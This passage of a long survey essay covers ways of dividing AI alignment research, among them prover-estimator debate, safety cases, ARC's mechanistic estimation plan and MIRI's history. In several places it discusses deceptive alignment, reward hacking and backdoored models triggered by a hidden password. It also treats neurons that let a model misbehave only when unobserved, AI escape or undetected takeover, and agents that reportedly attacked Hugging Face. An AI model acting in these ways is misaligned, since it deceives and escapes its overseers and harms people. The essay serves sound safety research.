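5. Alice picks one subclaim, and they repeat the process from step 2, for higher stakes each time. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of Bob's new probabilities.

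Suppose Alice defends a false answer with ten subclaims. Exactly one of them is false, and neither debater can tell which. Under the old rules, Bob had to pick one subclaim to attack, and nine times out of ten he would pick a true one and lose. Now he can say that one of the ten is false and that it is equally likely to be any of them. This gives each subclaim a probability of 0.9 but Alice's answer a probability of 0.

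Alice now has to pick. If she bets that 0.9 is too low for some subclaim, and a person then judges it, her average gain is

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

If all ten subclaims were true, Alice would gain 0.1 from the same bet every time. Bob therefore loses by doubting her when she is right, but not when she is hiding a flaw that she cannot find.

With a thousand subclaims, however, Bob could reject a true answer by doubting each one by only 0.001, and Alice would gain almost nothing from exposing him. The protocol therefore needs honest arguments to be stable, meaning that small errors about the subclaims cannot greatly change the conclusion. The number ρ measures this, and a lower ρ means a more stable argument. An argument that needs all ten of its steps has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each step can be enough to guarantee that the argument fails. If 40 out of 60 studies find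 that a drug works, errors would have to overturn ten of the 40 to remove the majority. Each of the 40 would therefore need a 25% chance of being wrong, so ρ is 1/0.25 = 4.

### What the theorem proves

The main theorem has two halves. In both, d is the number of levels into which the argument divides:

- If Alice knows the answer to every subclaim and her argument is stable, she can gain at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, however powerful Bob is.
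- Whatever Alice does, there is a Bob, needing only moderately more computation than she does, who keeps her average gain to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η. The developers can make η smaller by giving Bob more computation.

Alice can therefore get close to the higher figure only by answering nearly every question correctly, so the developers can tell from her score whether training has worked. The limit on a dishonest Alice's score holds even if her argument is unstable, because instability causes the method to reject some true answers but not to accept false ones. Rejecting true answers does make the method less useful.

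Stability also makes training faster. With five rounds of ten subclaims each, a Bob who picked subclaims at random under the old rules would catch a single flaw about once in 100,000 (10^5) debates. With a ρ of 4, the new rules give a useful training signal after roughly 1,000 (4^5) debates.

A second theorem concerns what Alice will do if she plays her best strategy against a Bob who always gives his best reply to it. It guarantees that she is right more than 95% of the time, assuming that on almost every question she knows the answers to all the subclaims and her arguments are stable. With a ρ of 4 and five levels, each assumption may fail on only about one question in 410,000, which is demanding for questions about messy research.

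The proof also leaves a gap in the safety case, because it shows that a suitable Bob exists but not that training would find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct Bob by repeatedly correcting his probabilities wherever Alice could tell them from the truth. Each correction requires knowing the true answers, so nobody could run this procedure. The size of Bob's calculation also contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a round. This factor is 64 for two subclaims and about a billion for ten, so Alice has to divide her argument into very few parts at a time.

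Other holes remain. The guarantee holds only on average, so the judge may still reward a wrong answer to a particular question. The guarantee also assumes that the human judgement in the last round is correct. Alice might hide information in the wording of her subclaims. Mathematical proofs are usually unstable, since one wrong step can invalidate them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give machine-checked proofs for mathematical claims and use the new protocol for the rest.

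An early version of the theorem contained an error because it defined stability with the wrong kind of probability. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun, of the University of California, Berkeley, and the University of Texas at Austin, found and fixed the error, and became coauthors on the version dated July 2026. A few weeks before that date, Irving was still telling Reed, "We don't have a good solution to this problem", though he then made an exception for different protocols. Prover-estimator debate is at best a partial solution, and until someone trains capable models with it, nobody will know how often real arguments are stable. Existing models offer little help with this because, according to Irving, their reasoning fails after only a few turns of debate.

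### Paying for the missing pieces

In July 2025, UK AISI opened a fund of over £15 million for alignment research (*Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). On the government's grants website, UK AISI listed as one priority how to design AI systems that do not attempt dangerous actions in the first place. The fund's research areas include guarantees for reinforcement learning, as well as learning theory, which could help show whether training reaches the best play.

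By February 2026, the fund had grown to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and had awarded its first grants to 60 projects in eight countries, according to a government announcement reproduced by Granted AI, a website that lists grants. The average is about £450,000 per project, and UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* gives a range of £50,000 to £1 million. The government had planned a second round for summer 2026, but AISI later closed applications and said it was unlikely to run a similar programme that year.

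Brooks (2026) reports in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* that four of the projects are Canadian and receive up to $165,000 a year each. Linglong Kong and Bei Jiang lead two of them, which the Canadian AI institute Amii (2026) describes as work on making advanced AI systems more trustworthy and secure.

In late 2026 the fund's projects had been running for less than a year, so it is too early to judge the fund by its results. The correction to the debate theorem is better evidence for the method, because three complexity theorists repaired a central part of the sketch once someone had stated it precisely. But they list other grants in their acknowledgements, so the repair can't be attributed to the fund.

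Several of the people behind the agenda have since left AISI. In *Reflections on AISI* (2026), Irving writes that no single approach to alignment is "all that likely to work". He and Jacob Pfau, another author of the debate sketch, helped found Resolution, a nonprofit that hopes to use partial success in one area to fill gaps left by partial success in another. For example, learning theory might show which debate strategies training can reach.

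### The claim that nobody wrote down

A safety case shows which of its claims lack support but not which claims are missing. Buhl and colleagues list three ways their ideal process might go wrong and add a side-claim that there are no others, which they would support with evidence that enough people had looked for more. Another side-claim is that the agent could cause harm only through false research, malicious code or escape. If either list is incomplete, developers could fill every hole in the sketch and still have an unsafe system.

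One reader of AISI's agenda thought it was missing a kind of subproblem. The team wants to define fuzzy notions before using them, but the reader argued that defining some of these notions properly is as hard as the entire alignment problem. For instance, the team wants debates to withstand systematic human error, but in a detailed enough model of people, nearly every error is systematic. Researchers would then have to study how a system can safely build up such notions or take them from other learned processes.

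A member of the team replied that the team doesn't need to define human error fully. It can assume that judges are wrong about some small, unknown fraction of questions, and design the debate to output uncertainty whenever errors in that fraction could change the answer. This is still a strong assumption about people, but a weaker one than assuming their errors are random. The team member also said that writing the sketch had made exploration hacking seem a larger part of the problem to the team.

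This answers the reader's example better than it answers the general objection. A stronger defence is that a claim is easier to criticise once it is written down. The mistake in the debate theorem is an example, because the sketch had marked where a proof was needed and outsiders could check the proof offered. But this does not help with claims nobody has thought of. If AI systems produce much of the evidence, their errors may also compound when developers combine it.

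*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds a complaint from safety engineers, that alignment researchers have borrowed the term "safety case" but departed from established practice. In other industries, a safety case helps people reduce hazards throughout a system's life, whereas alignment researchers mostly use it to justify releasing a finished system. This criticism is only partly fair to the debate sketch, which starts from the training method and includes training during use. But the sketch is about whether the trained agent is safe to use, and a capable model can also do damage during training or testing.

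### Safety cases for training runs

OpenAI faced this problem in the summer of 2026. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, the company paused some of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold until it had more evidence of alignment (Help Net Security, *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, 2026). *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (OpenAI, 28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, but OpenAI calls that an "aspirational north star" because new and unexpected behaviour at each level of capability makes AI harder to analyse than aircraft or power stations.

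*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (Bu Shuqing, 2026), a Chinese news report on the guidelines, describes how this would work. The documentation has to cover training for good behaviour, the isolation of the model from other systems, and live monitoring. Another team member then looks for holes in the case, independently estimates the risk, and writes a dissent report, to which the people running the training have to respond. Senior leaders, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to an urgent safety alert in time, training pauses automatically. If someone discovers a new weakness that could invalidate the case, the company pauses every run that depends on that case.

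The dissent report is meant to find the claim that nobody wrote down. Its weakness is that the writer and the reviewers all work for a company that wants the run to continue. However, OpenAI also plans to give auditors enough access to check the case.

OpenAI's safety cases require less of training than AISI's sketch, in which Buhl and colleagues want to show that training makes a model honest. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) says that the company has introduced safety cases and requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage. It also says that OpenAI cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm, so during research it depends heavily on security and on keeping models away from the live internet. Engineers can test these barriers now, and OpenAI has its strongest models try to break out of them. But a case based on the barriers has to be remade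 for each more capable model, and it provides little evidence of what the model would do outside them.

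## The Alignment Research Center's plan and its missing parts

Barriers and behavioural tests give little evidence of what a model would do in untested situations. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which Christiano founded in 2021, wants to get this evidence from the model's internal structure. According to *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025), ARC has a reputation for being unusually theoretical. Its researchers want to use a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, to estimate how often the model would fail catastrophically. Developers would then train the model until the estimate was small enough.

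Suppose a model fails catastrophically once in a million uses. A developer who tests it 10,000 times has about a 1% chance of seeing a failure, and ordinary training cannot correct a failure that never occurs during training. But the model will probably fail this way once it is widely used.

ARC's Michael Winer, a physicist, explains the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), though he speaks only for himself. It has four steps:

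1. Monitor training and detect structure as it enters the weights.
2. Turn that structure into advice for an estimator.
3. Give the estimator a description of the inputs the model will meet, and estimate the probability of a catastrophe.
4. Train the model to make this estimate smaller.

The plan needs four ingredients, and a fifth is optional. Apart from the optional one, the division is conjunctive.

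| Ingredient | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Estimators that need no samples | a network's weights and a description of its inputs | an estimate of some average, such as how often the network fails |
| Tools for finding structure | the training process | advice that makes the estimator more accurate |
| A way to handle real data | examples from an unknown source | a description of the source that the estimator can use |
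| Something to align to | the model's outputs, or states of the world | a score for how good they are |
| Mechanistic anomaly detection (optional) | one output, and an explanation of why the model usually does well | a verdict on whether the output looks good for the right reasons |

### Estimating without samples

Researchers usually estimate how a network behaves on average by running it on many random inputs and taking the mean. In *Competing with sampling* (2025), ARC proposed the Matching Sampling Principle. Under its average-case version, for any type of network and any level of precision, there is a "mechanistic" estimator that does at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of that type.

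Winer admits that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". Its usual rule is never to assume that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule also applies to a network's parts, so if two neurons are active together on 100 sampled inputs, the estimator must not assume that they usually are. The rule matters because a deceptive model's behaviour in tests is a bad guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

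He illustrates the rule with a question about numbers. What share of the numbers up to 2^30, which is about 1.07 billion, have an even number of prime factors? Repeated factors count separately, so 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three. Let λ(i) be 1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The average of λ over all the numbers gives the answer, and an average of zero would mean exactly half. Someone who has checked m of the numbers can estimate this average in two ways:

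sampling estimate = (sum of λ over the checked numbers) / m

mechanistic estimate = (sum of λ over the checked numbers) / 2^30

Suppose you check 1,000 of the 2^30 numbers and find that 520 have an even number of prime factors and 480 an odd number. If even counts as +1 and odd as −1, the sum is 40. The sampling estimate of the average is 40/1,000, or 0.04, which means that 52% of the numbers are even in this sense. This estimate relies on the assumption that the billion unchecked numbers resemble the checked ones. The mechanistic estimate relies on the assumptions that even and odd are equally common and that one number's value doesn't help predict another's. Each unchecked number therefore keeps an estimate of zero, so the estimated average is 40/2^30, or about 0.00000004, and the even share is almost exactly half.

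If the values behave like independent coin tosses, the true average is typically about 1/√(2^30), or 0.00003, away from zero, so the mechanistic estimate is wrong by about that much. The sampling estimate is typically wrong by about 1/√1000, or 0.03, which is a thousand times more. This result depends almost entirely on the assumptions. Mathematicians have proved the first but not the second. Winer says the second would follow from the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open conjecture.

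Bad assumptions would make the estimate very inaccurate. If 90% of the numbers were 1, a few dozen samples would be enough to show this, but the mechanistic estimate would still be close to half. ARC claims that any such failure has a reason, and that the estimator would do well again if given that reason as advice.

### The result for random networks

ARC's best result so far concerns multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), simple neural networks in which every unit in one layer is connected to every unit in the next. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of MLPs with random weights over random inputs, without running the networks. UK AISI's Alignment Project helped fund the work.

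Their method, cumulant propagation, uses numbers called cumulants to describe how activity varies within a layer. First-order cumulants are averages, and second-order ones are variances and covariances. Higher orders measure how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. The algorithm calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the previous layer until it reaches the output.

For a network with n units in each layer and a target error of ε, sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². Wu and colleagues prove that their best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is faster by a factor of n, ignoring constants. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, a small enough target error and units whose responses are polynomials. In experiments with more common units, 256 per layer, the best versions beat sampling by a factor of around 1,000 with two hidden layers and 10 to 100 with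 four. With eight, they began to do worse than sampling when they tracked cumulants up to the fourth order.

The results for rare events matter more for safety. The researchers changed the end of the network so that it gave 1 if a value exceeded 3 and 0 otherwise, then estimated how often it gave 1. Their algorithm had a typical error of under 30% for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, using about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. That many samples would have a 99% chance of including no such event.

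ARC also used the estimates to train a small network to imitate another small network. This worked, but slightly less efficiently than ordinary training. The comparisons count arithmetic operations, but ARC notes in *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, because nobody has seriously tried to optimise them for real hardware.

ARC compares these results to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out with random weights. The inductive step would be to update the estimator each time training changes the weights, and ARC expects this to be much harder. In a trained network, particular high-order cumulants can become important, and the present algorithm does not identify which ones to track. *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* describes other ARC methods that compete with sampling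 on several random mathematical problems. But in the discussion of *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026), Christiano says that ARC cannot yet explain even the simplest trained networks. He would consider it a huge milestone to explain the very small networks collected in AlgZoo. A reader described one of these as having only 432 parameters and claimed to have calculated its accuracy exactly from the weights, but that work is not public.

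### Structure that training adds

ARC assumes that when an estimator built for random networks is badly wrong about a trained one, there is a structural reason, an assumption it calls the no-coincidence principle. For example, a random circuit made of reversible logic gates should almost never return every input unchanged. If one does, there should be an explanation. The second half of the circuit might undo the first, for instance.

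The missing tool would find such reasons during training and turn them into advice. Winer's best guess is that the advice should be some kind of compressed description. His example is AlphaZero, which learned board games by playing against itself. Its network is large, but the rules of the games, the learning algorithm and a random seed determine every weight. This description is short, but using it requires repeating the training. The advice might therefore also include a longer program that runs faster, an even longer one that runs faster still, and so on.

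Winer calls many of these thoughts "half-baked" because ARC doesn't fully understand a single non-trivial problem of this kind. He writes that good toy examples would be a huge win and that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

ARC plans to watch training as well as examine the finished network, because cryptographic scrambling could hide misbehavior in the finished network. Most cryptographers believe that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible, meaning that a program can be scrambled so that, roughly speaking, nobody with realistic computing power can learn more from its code than from running it. Suppose a model misbehaves only when it sees a certain password of 20 random letters. Testers will not find the password by chance, since there are about 2 × 10^28 possibilities. If someone had scrambled the model's weights in this way, reading them would not reveal the password either.

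An observer who watched the training could note each new structure as it entered the weights. Whenever the model learned a fact, the estimator would receive it too. Winer's example is a chemical that makes refrigerators work better but destroys the ozone layer. If the model alone knew about the damage, human overseers might approve its plan, but an estimator with the same knowledge should recognise the catastrophe. He accepts that this approach is, very loosely, like training a second model that is honest by design.

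The cryptographic argument shows that the finished weights may not be enough in the worst case. It doesn't show that watching training would be enough, or that ordinary training hides things this well. Watching training also raises a practical problem. David Matolcsi, who worked at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025, pointed out that a company might only be training an old model further. ARC might then have to ask the company to start again from scratch.

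### Why simple pieces are not enough

Winer calls it "extremely bad" to judge a network safe by examining each neuron separately, because deception lies in how the components interact. A single neuron is too simple to be deceptively aligned, so even a deceptive network would pass this check. For instance, one group of neurons might detect whether anyone is watching, and another might compare plans. Each group is harmless and useful on its own, but together they could allow the model to behave badly only when nobody is watching.

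The pieces therefore have to be independent as well as simple. Suppose an estimator ignores 10,000 small effects, each moving the result up or down by 1. If the effects are independent, they mostly cancel, and the total is typically about √10,000, or 100. If they all push in the same direction, the total is 10,000. Layered safeguards have a similar problem when a shared cause can make several of them fail together.

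Many of ARC's algorithms therefore add up terms that are uncorrelated as far as a clever observer with limited computing power can tell. The prime-factor estimate does this, with one term for each number. Neurons can't serve as these terms because their activities are correlated. Training may also create correlations that a random network lacks, so finding independent pieces in a trained network depends on the missing tool for finding structure.

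### Learning about the world from samples

The estimator also needs information about the inputs the model will receive. Nobody can work out mechanistically how often people ask a chatbot for help with homework rather than relationships, so developers have to look at real conversations. This seems to break ARC's rule against relying on samples. Winer replies that training has heavily optimised the model's weights to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, whereas nothing has optimised the world in this way. He makes an exception for data that someone has deliberately poisoned.

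Using samples only to learn about the data helps even in a simple case. Suppose a value x follows a bell curve with a known variance of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 1, and the task is to estimate the average of x². Squaring each of 100 samples and taking the mean gives an expected squared error of 0.06. Using the samples to estimate the mean of x, then squaring that estimate and adding the variance, reduces the expected squared error to about 0.04. Both errors shrink at the same rate as the number of samples grows, but the second method needs about a third fewer samples for the same accuracy.

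Real conversations do not follow a known curve with one unknown number. ARC has spent very little time on them, though Winer thinks the problem has recently gone from one nobody knew how to approach to a series of bounded technical questions.

### Something to align to

Even with a perfect estimator, ARC would still need a quantity to estimate. It wants a mathematically well-defined function that scores a model's outputs, or states of the world, by how good they are. The function can be slow and impractical because nobody would have to run it on every output.

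Winer considers two ways to get one without writing down morality as a set of rules. The AI could defer to what its user later decides, which is a form of corrigibility, or to its own guess about what an idealised version of the user would decide. In the version he finds most plausible, the AI helps the user stay safe and learn about the world, and leaves hard questions to the user's future self. But the AI must not be able to raise its score by influencing that later judgement. Otherwise it could score just as well by making the user think the world is good as by making it good, as happened with the robot hand that hovered in front of the ball.

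Winer calls this the most neglected part of the agenda. Few people understand both ARC's methods and the wider field well enough to work on it, and he expects ARC will not be able to test any answers for years.

While Matolcsi was at ARC, its researchers often assumed they already had a reliable but slow "catastrophe detector". This might be a weaker, trusted model that thinks for a long time about each action. Christiano suggests asking the estimator how likely something would be to look horribly wrong if people investigated an incident. He recognizes that this would fail if an AI took over in a way that no investigation would notice.

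### Good results for the wrong reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to fill that hole. If developers understood why a model usually does well, they might be able to tell when it did well on a particular input for a different reason. In ARC's earlier example of the diamond in the vault, the detector should raise an alarm if the cameras show a diamond only because a thief has left a picture of one.

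Winer thinks a working detector would solve both deceptive alignment and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score without doing what its makers wanted. However, nobody has turned the idea into a precise mathematical conjecture, let alone found serious evidence for it, and the work is mostly on hold. Winer cannot explain how the detector would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can, though many of his colleagues remain optimistic.

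Matolcsi writes that outsiders raised questions within minutes of hearing about the idea, such as what happens if the AI builds a robot to tamper with the cameras. He could answer that the explanation should carry over to what the robot does, but he couldn't say what this meant. A similar question arises for impact measures when an agent builds a helper.

### What has changed since the earlier overviews

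An older ARC post, *Can we efficiently explain model behaviors?*, divided the plan into three challenges: defining what an explanation is, finding explanations of important behaviour, and checking whether a particular case happened because of a given explanation. It named finding explanations as the likely main technical risk. In *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, Jacob Hilton later presented ARC's separate papers as parts of one research vision. *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda* recommends reading Hilton's overview before three posts in which Matolcsi criticises the plan. Winer says that both overviews came out before much of what ARC now considers central.

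The biggest change is that ARC has a target it can measure. Researchers can check whether an estimator beats sampling, even if they never agree on whether something counts as an explanation. In a 2026 reply to Matolcsi's criticisms, ARC said that two of the obstacles he raised have also become much smaller.

One missing part was a way to decide which facts need explaining. A language model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of events in the world, and nothing inside the model explains those events. ARC used to think it might also have to accept some facts about reasoning without explanation, such as that a queen in chess is worth nine pawns. But then it would have had little reason not to accept "the model tells the truth" without explanation too. ARC now wants to explain everything that follows from computation, and to learn only facts about the data from samples.

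The other problem was how to divide effort in the search for explanations. A model might know that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth without knowing that gravity explains both. Matolcsi feared that a search for good explanations would waste its effort rediscovering Newton's theory and never reach the model's deceptive plans. ARC now wants one explanation, roughly as large as the model itself, that covers everything the model has learned. The estimator would handle unstructured details by using more computation on them.

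These answers make the plan clearer and more ambitious. The ARC reply concedes that they move the difficulty to the earlier steps, so the main technical risk is still the one in the old post. Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, a fairly simple statement about grids of 1s and −1s, but ARC's researchers found no simple argument for why it should be true. ARC also does not promise that an AI built by an aligned AI will be aligned.

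One reader of Christiano's post objected that alignment is a relation between a model, people's intentions and the circumstances, so no analysis of the model's computation could reveal which differences matter. This is a fair criticism of any claim that the estimator alone would solve the problem, but Winer lists something to align to as a separate ingredient. Another reader asked why a model that games behavioural tests would not learn to game the explanations too. Christiano answered that behavioural training cannot distinguish two models that act alike in training, whereas a mechanistic estimate could penalise the one that would behave badly elsewhere.

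His answer depends on the estimator remaining accurate while developers train against it. Wu and colleagues prove guarantees that hold on average over random weights, but training for a low estimate would favour any weights for which the estimate was too low. They call networks with adversarially chosen weights a key challenge, and think an estimator would probably need access to the process that chose the weights.

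Christiano says the plan depends on two bets. The first is that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding them for neural networks is feasible, which he gives less than even odds. Matolcsi thinks the ambitious plan has about zero chance of succeeding, and recalls that his colleagues usually said 10–20%. In August 2026, Christiano gave ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time. He thinks that if ARC is going to fail, there is a significant probability it will find out within six to twelve months.

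## Who works on which part, and in what order

ARC has estimators that beat sampling on random networks, but it has no tool for finding the structure that training adds, and its plan fails without one. Any group working on a conjunctive division may face a similar choice between extending the parts that are going well and working on the part that may turn out to be impossible.

### Hardest part first, or easy parts first

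A contributor to LessWrong argued for starting with the hardest part. If a solution needs A, B and C, and nobody can solve C, the work on A and B is wasted. Suppose each part takes two years, A and B each have a 90% chance of success, C has a 20% chance, and researchers stop as soon as one part fails. The expected time spent is then

C first: 2 + 0.2 × 2 + 0.2 × 0.9 × 2 = 2.8 years

C last: 2 + 0.9 × 2 + 0.9 × 0.9 × 2 = 5.4 years

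The chance of solving everything is about 16% in either order. But a team that starts with C will usually find out after two years that it needs another plan.

This advantage depends on C being quick to test. If C takes 20 years, the expected time is 20.8 years with C first and 20.0 years with C last. For independent parts, the cheapest order starts with the lowest value of

years needed / chance of failure

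Each part's score is the years it takes divided by its chance of failure, and the part with the lowest score goes first. A and B each score 2/0.1 = 20. C scores 2.5 if it takes two years, so it goes first, but 25 if it takes twenty, so it goes last. The "hardest" part can therefore mean the one most likely to fail, which is a reason to do it early, or the slowest one, which is a reason to do it later.

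A reader replied that a frightening part is often avoidable. The reader would start with the hardest part only if there were some reason to think the whole problem is solvable, if one couldn't get most of the value without the hardest part, and if it would take substantial effort to check whether the approaches to the easier parts will work. The reader thought this combination almost never occurred.

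The reader's example was a company that matches parents with childcare. Its problems include balancing its advertising between parents and providers, checking the providers' licences, and showing everyone a calendar that is always available and correct. A well-known result in computer science rules out such a calendar, because two computers that lose contact cannot both keep accepting bookings and stay consistent. A company that insisted on solving the calendar problem first would therefore never open, even though connections rarely fail for long and a slightly outdated calendar is usually good enough.

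The original contributor answered that a business can make some money with some of its problems unsolved, whereas an AI that people understand 90% of the way may still kill them. The advice to start with the hardest part was meant only for problems in which every part is necessary. The reader doubted that AI risk was such a problem, because this assumes that a single misaligned system could take control of everything. The reader thought better tools for reading a model's internals would have some value even if nobody found a general way to make one agent act faithfully for another. Much of the world economy goes towards coping with the lack of such a method among humans, which suggests that it is very hard to find.

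The contributor then revised the original proposal to say that researchers should keep splitting large tasks until they can see how to do each piece. Ideally, no hardest part would remain, and researchers would then choose which task to split next. This seems a better rule, though it assumes that the hard part can be split, which Soares and Wentworth doubt.

In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022), Dan Hendrycks and Mantas Mazeika argue for starting on hard parts early by studying small empirical versions of problems that will matter later. Hubinger and colleagues did this in their backdoor experiment, where they built a model that hid its bad behaviour instead of waiting for one to appear. A small version makes the hard part quicker to test, which raises its priority in the calculation. The risk, which Yudkowsky raised about toy systems, is that the small version may leave out whatever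 makes the real problem hard.

### What became of MIRI's agenda

MIRI's 2014 agenda is the best-documented attempt to divide the problem and work through the parts. Its largest part was highly reliable agent design, which Soares and Fallenstein divided into realistic world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty (how to assign probabilities to claims one has not had time to prove) and Vingean reflection.

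Daniel Dewey, who led work on technical AI safety at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, assessed this part in 2017. He and his colleagues had spent over 100 hours trying to write a detailed case for it, but he fell back on a simple argument that people who lack a satisfying account of how an AI should reason will make many mistakes in designing it, and that even minor mistakes could be catastrophic.

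Dewey agreed that existing theories were unsatisfying. But he put the chance that a mature version of this research would significantly help people build aligned systems at about 20% if there were little other alignment research, and at about 10% given the alternatives. He had found no case in which a complete set of axioms for reasoning had helped anyone fix or design a real AI system. The work had little support among AI researchers, including the seven computer science professors and one graduate student who had reviewed some of MIRI's papers. He also saw more promise in training systems to reason in ways people demonstrate or approve of. Still, he wanted the work to continue at roughly its current size, because hardly anyone else would do it.

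Soares replied that MIRI did not expect each research problem to prevent one particular failure. It worked on logical uncertainty, for example, because any system reasoning about the physical world must handle it, and understanding how should help with many failures at once. He compared the danger to an early-1970s decision about how the C programming language marks the end of a piece of text, which still causes security holes. MIRI's approach makes its agenda harder to judge as a division of the problem, because if a part has no definite use in the whole, nobody can say exactly what its solution must deliver. Another reader suspected that the rival approach looked better mainly because fewer people had criticised it.

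MIRI itself had already begun exploring new directions in 2017 while continuing the older agenda, according to *MIRI 2017 Fundraiser and Strategy Update*. It kept much of the new work private, and MIRI's *2018 Update* (2018) explains its decision to share less by default. In the new work, MIRI looked for foundations for AI that did not rely on the usual way of training neural networks, in which an algorithm makes many small adjustments that each improve the score.

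In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares says that the programme begun in 2017 had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. They stopped partly because the work was moving too slowly compared with how soon they expected AGI. People sometimes misread "largely failed" as MIRI's verdict on its 2014 agenda. Public work on agency continued, including Garrabrant's new framework for describing an agent without assuming a fixed boundary between it and the world.

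MIRI stopped hosting the older agenda four years later. Bourgon (2024), in *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, explained that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI had lost hope that anyone would find technical solutions in time, and the public had taken warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI expected. In a poll in autumn 2023, most of MIRI's researchers expected AGI in under ten years. One staff member disagreed with the new priorities in a footnote, arguing that research was still what MIRI could do best in the medium to long term. Soares and Yudkowsky thought people should first find ways to make humans more intelligent, then leave alignment to those humans.

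The Agent Foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024 because, according to MIRI (2024), Soares and Yudkowsky had become increasingly pessimistic about such work producing significant results in the time available. MIRI's leaders had considered keeping the team as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella. Team member Abram Demski wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024) that MIRI had "eliminated" the team. In the discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee, speaking personally, called the team "a slam dunk at the time" because its ideas had become basic to discussions of agency, but said that the research push of 2020 and 2021 had produced essentially nothing.

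A division fails if people solve every part and the whole still does not work, or if they solve the whole without needing the parts. Neither has happened here. MIRI's researchers solved pieces of the parts, such as logical induction, and then ran out of time by their own estimate. Their failure to finish is weak evidence about whether these were the right parts. Dewey came closer to objecting to the division itself, because he thought one part might never connect to real systems. The success since 2017 of systems trained on human data supports him on that point, though it does not prove that training on human approval will keep more capable systems safe.

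The division also helped people outside MIRI find problems to work on. Dewey reported that by 2017 researchers at the Center for Human-Compatible AI in Berkeley were publishing on the agenda's other two parts, value specification and error tolerance. Demski's theorems on when an agent trusts its later self appeared the year after he left MIRI. Work on a list of problems can continue after the organisation that wrote the list is gone, if other people are willing to fund it.

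### Which parts have people working on them

The field has no central plan, so part of the problem can go unstaffed without anyone deciding that it should. In 2023 OpenAI started a team to solve the alignment of superintelligence, AI far more capable than people, within four years. MIRI reported that OpenAI disbanded the team in 2024 after both its leaders left. One of them, Jan Leike, said the team had struggled to get enough computing power. In 2026 Chi Nguyen and Peter Barnett warned that almost nobody was working directly on aligning superintelligence.

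In August 2026, Gunnar Zarncke, who had followed the field since LessWrong's early days, used language models to help him draw up a table with a row for each research agenda and a column for each open problem. In each cell he recorded what kind of evidence the agenda had for the problem, such as a theory, a simulation or an experiment. He listed eleven open problems, including value learning, corrigibility, successors that cheat on the checks meant to keep them safe, and the gap between a good safety case and a safe system.

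To draw the table, Zarncke tried to reduce each problem to a statement that could be true or false, which forced him to split some of them. He split value learning into what people value and whom or what those values apply to. Corrigibility became the questions of whether a system keeps accepting correction and whether anyone has interfered with how that correction reaches it. For example, a debate between AIs might lead an honest judge to the truth, but this is little use if something alters the judge's verdict before it reaches the training process.

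Four columns were nearly empty:

- whom or what values apply to
- tiling, or whether an agent can trust successors it cannot fully check
- coordination between AI systems that cannot communicate
- what people would want if they knew and thought more

Two of these are old MIRI subjects. Tiling belongs to the research agenda whose team MIRI let go, and Muehlhauser listed the last one as an open problem in 2012.

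An empty column does not always mean neglect. Zarncke says that researchers may have found the problem unnecessary, that they may describe the same work in different terms, or that he may have made a mistake. The row for his own project has an entry for nearly every problem, and he warns readers to treat it as advertising. The table counts kinds of evidence, not people, so a column with many entries could represent a handful of researchers working part-time. It is only a partial answer to Nguyen and Barnett, because many projects bear on the problems that a superintelligence would raise, but few may be aimed at one.

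Zarncke also drew a diagram of which statements depend on which others. He suggested that solving a problem near the top might clear the way for those below it, but cautioned that logical order may not be the best order for research. In the first version, working out what people would want on reflection looked like a separate route that could bypass five other problems, but he dropped this idea on 22 August after readers responded. One reader examined some of the computer-checked proofs behind the diagram and found that a result about debate amounted to saying that a wrong judge can give a wrong verdict. Zarncke agreed that it was trivial. Computer checking guarantees that a proof is valid, but people still have to judge whether the proven statement captures the problem it is named after.

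### Giving well-specified parts to AI systems

If there are too few researchers to cover every part of the problem, AI systems might do some of the work. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) reports that AI agents outperformed human researchers on one open problem, training a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision.

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) tried this on ten problems. For each problem, agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 had to find a way to train a small open model, with roughly two to seven billion parameters, to misbehave less. The work came from Anthropic and its fellows programme.

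| Failure | What the model does wrong |
|---|---|
| Sycophancy | gives in to a user's false belief |
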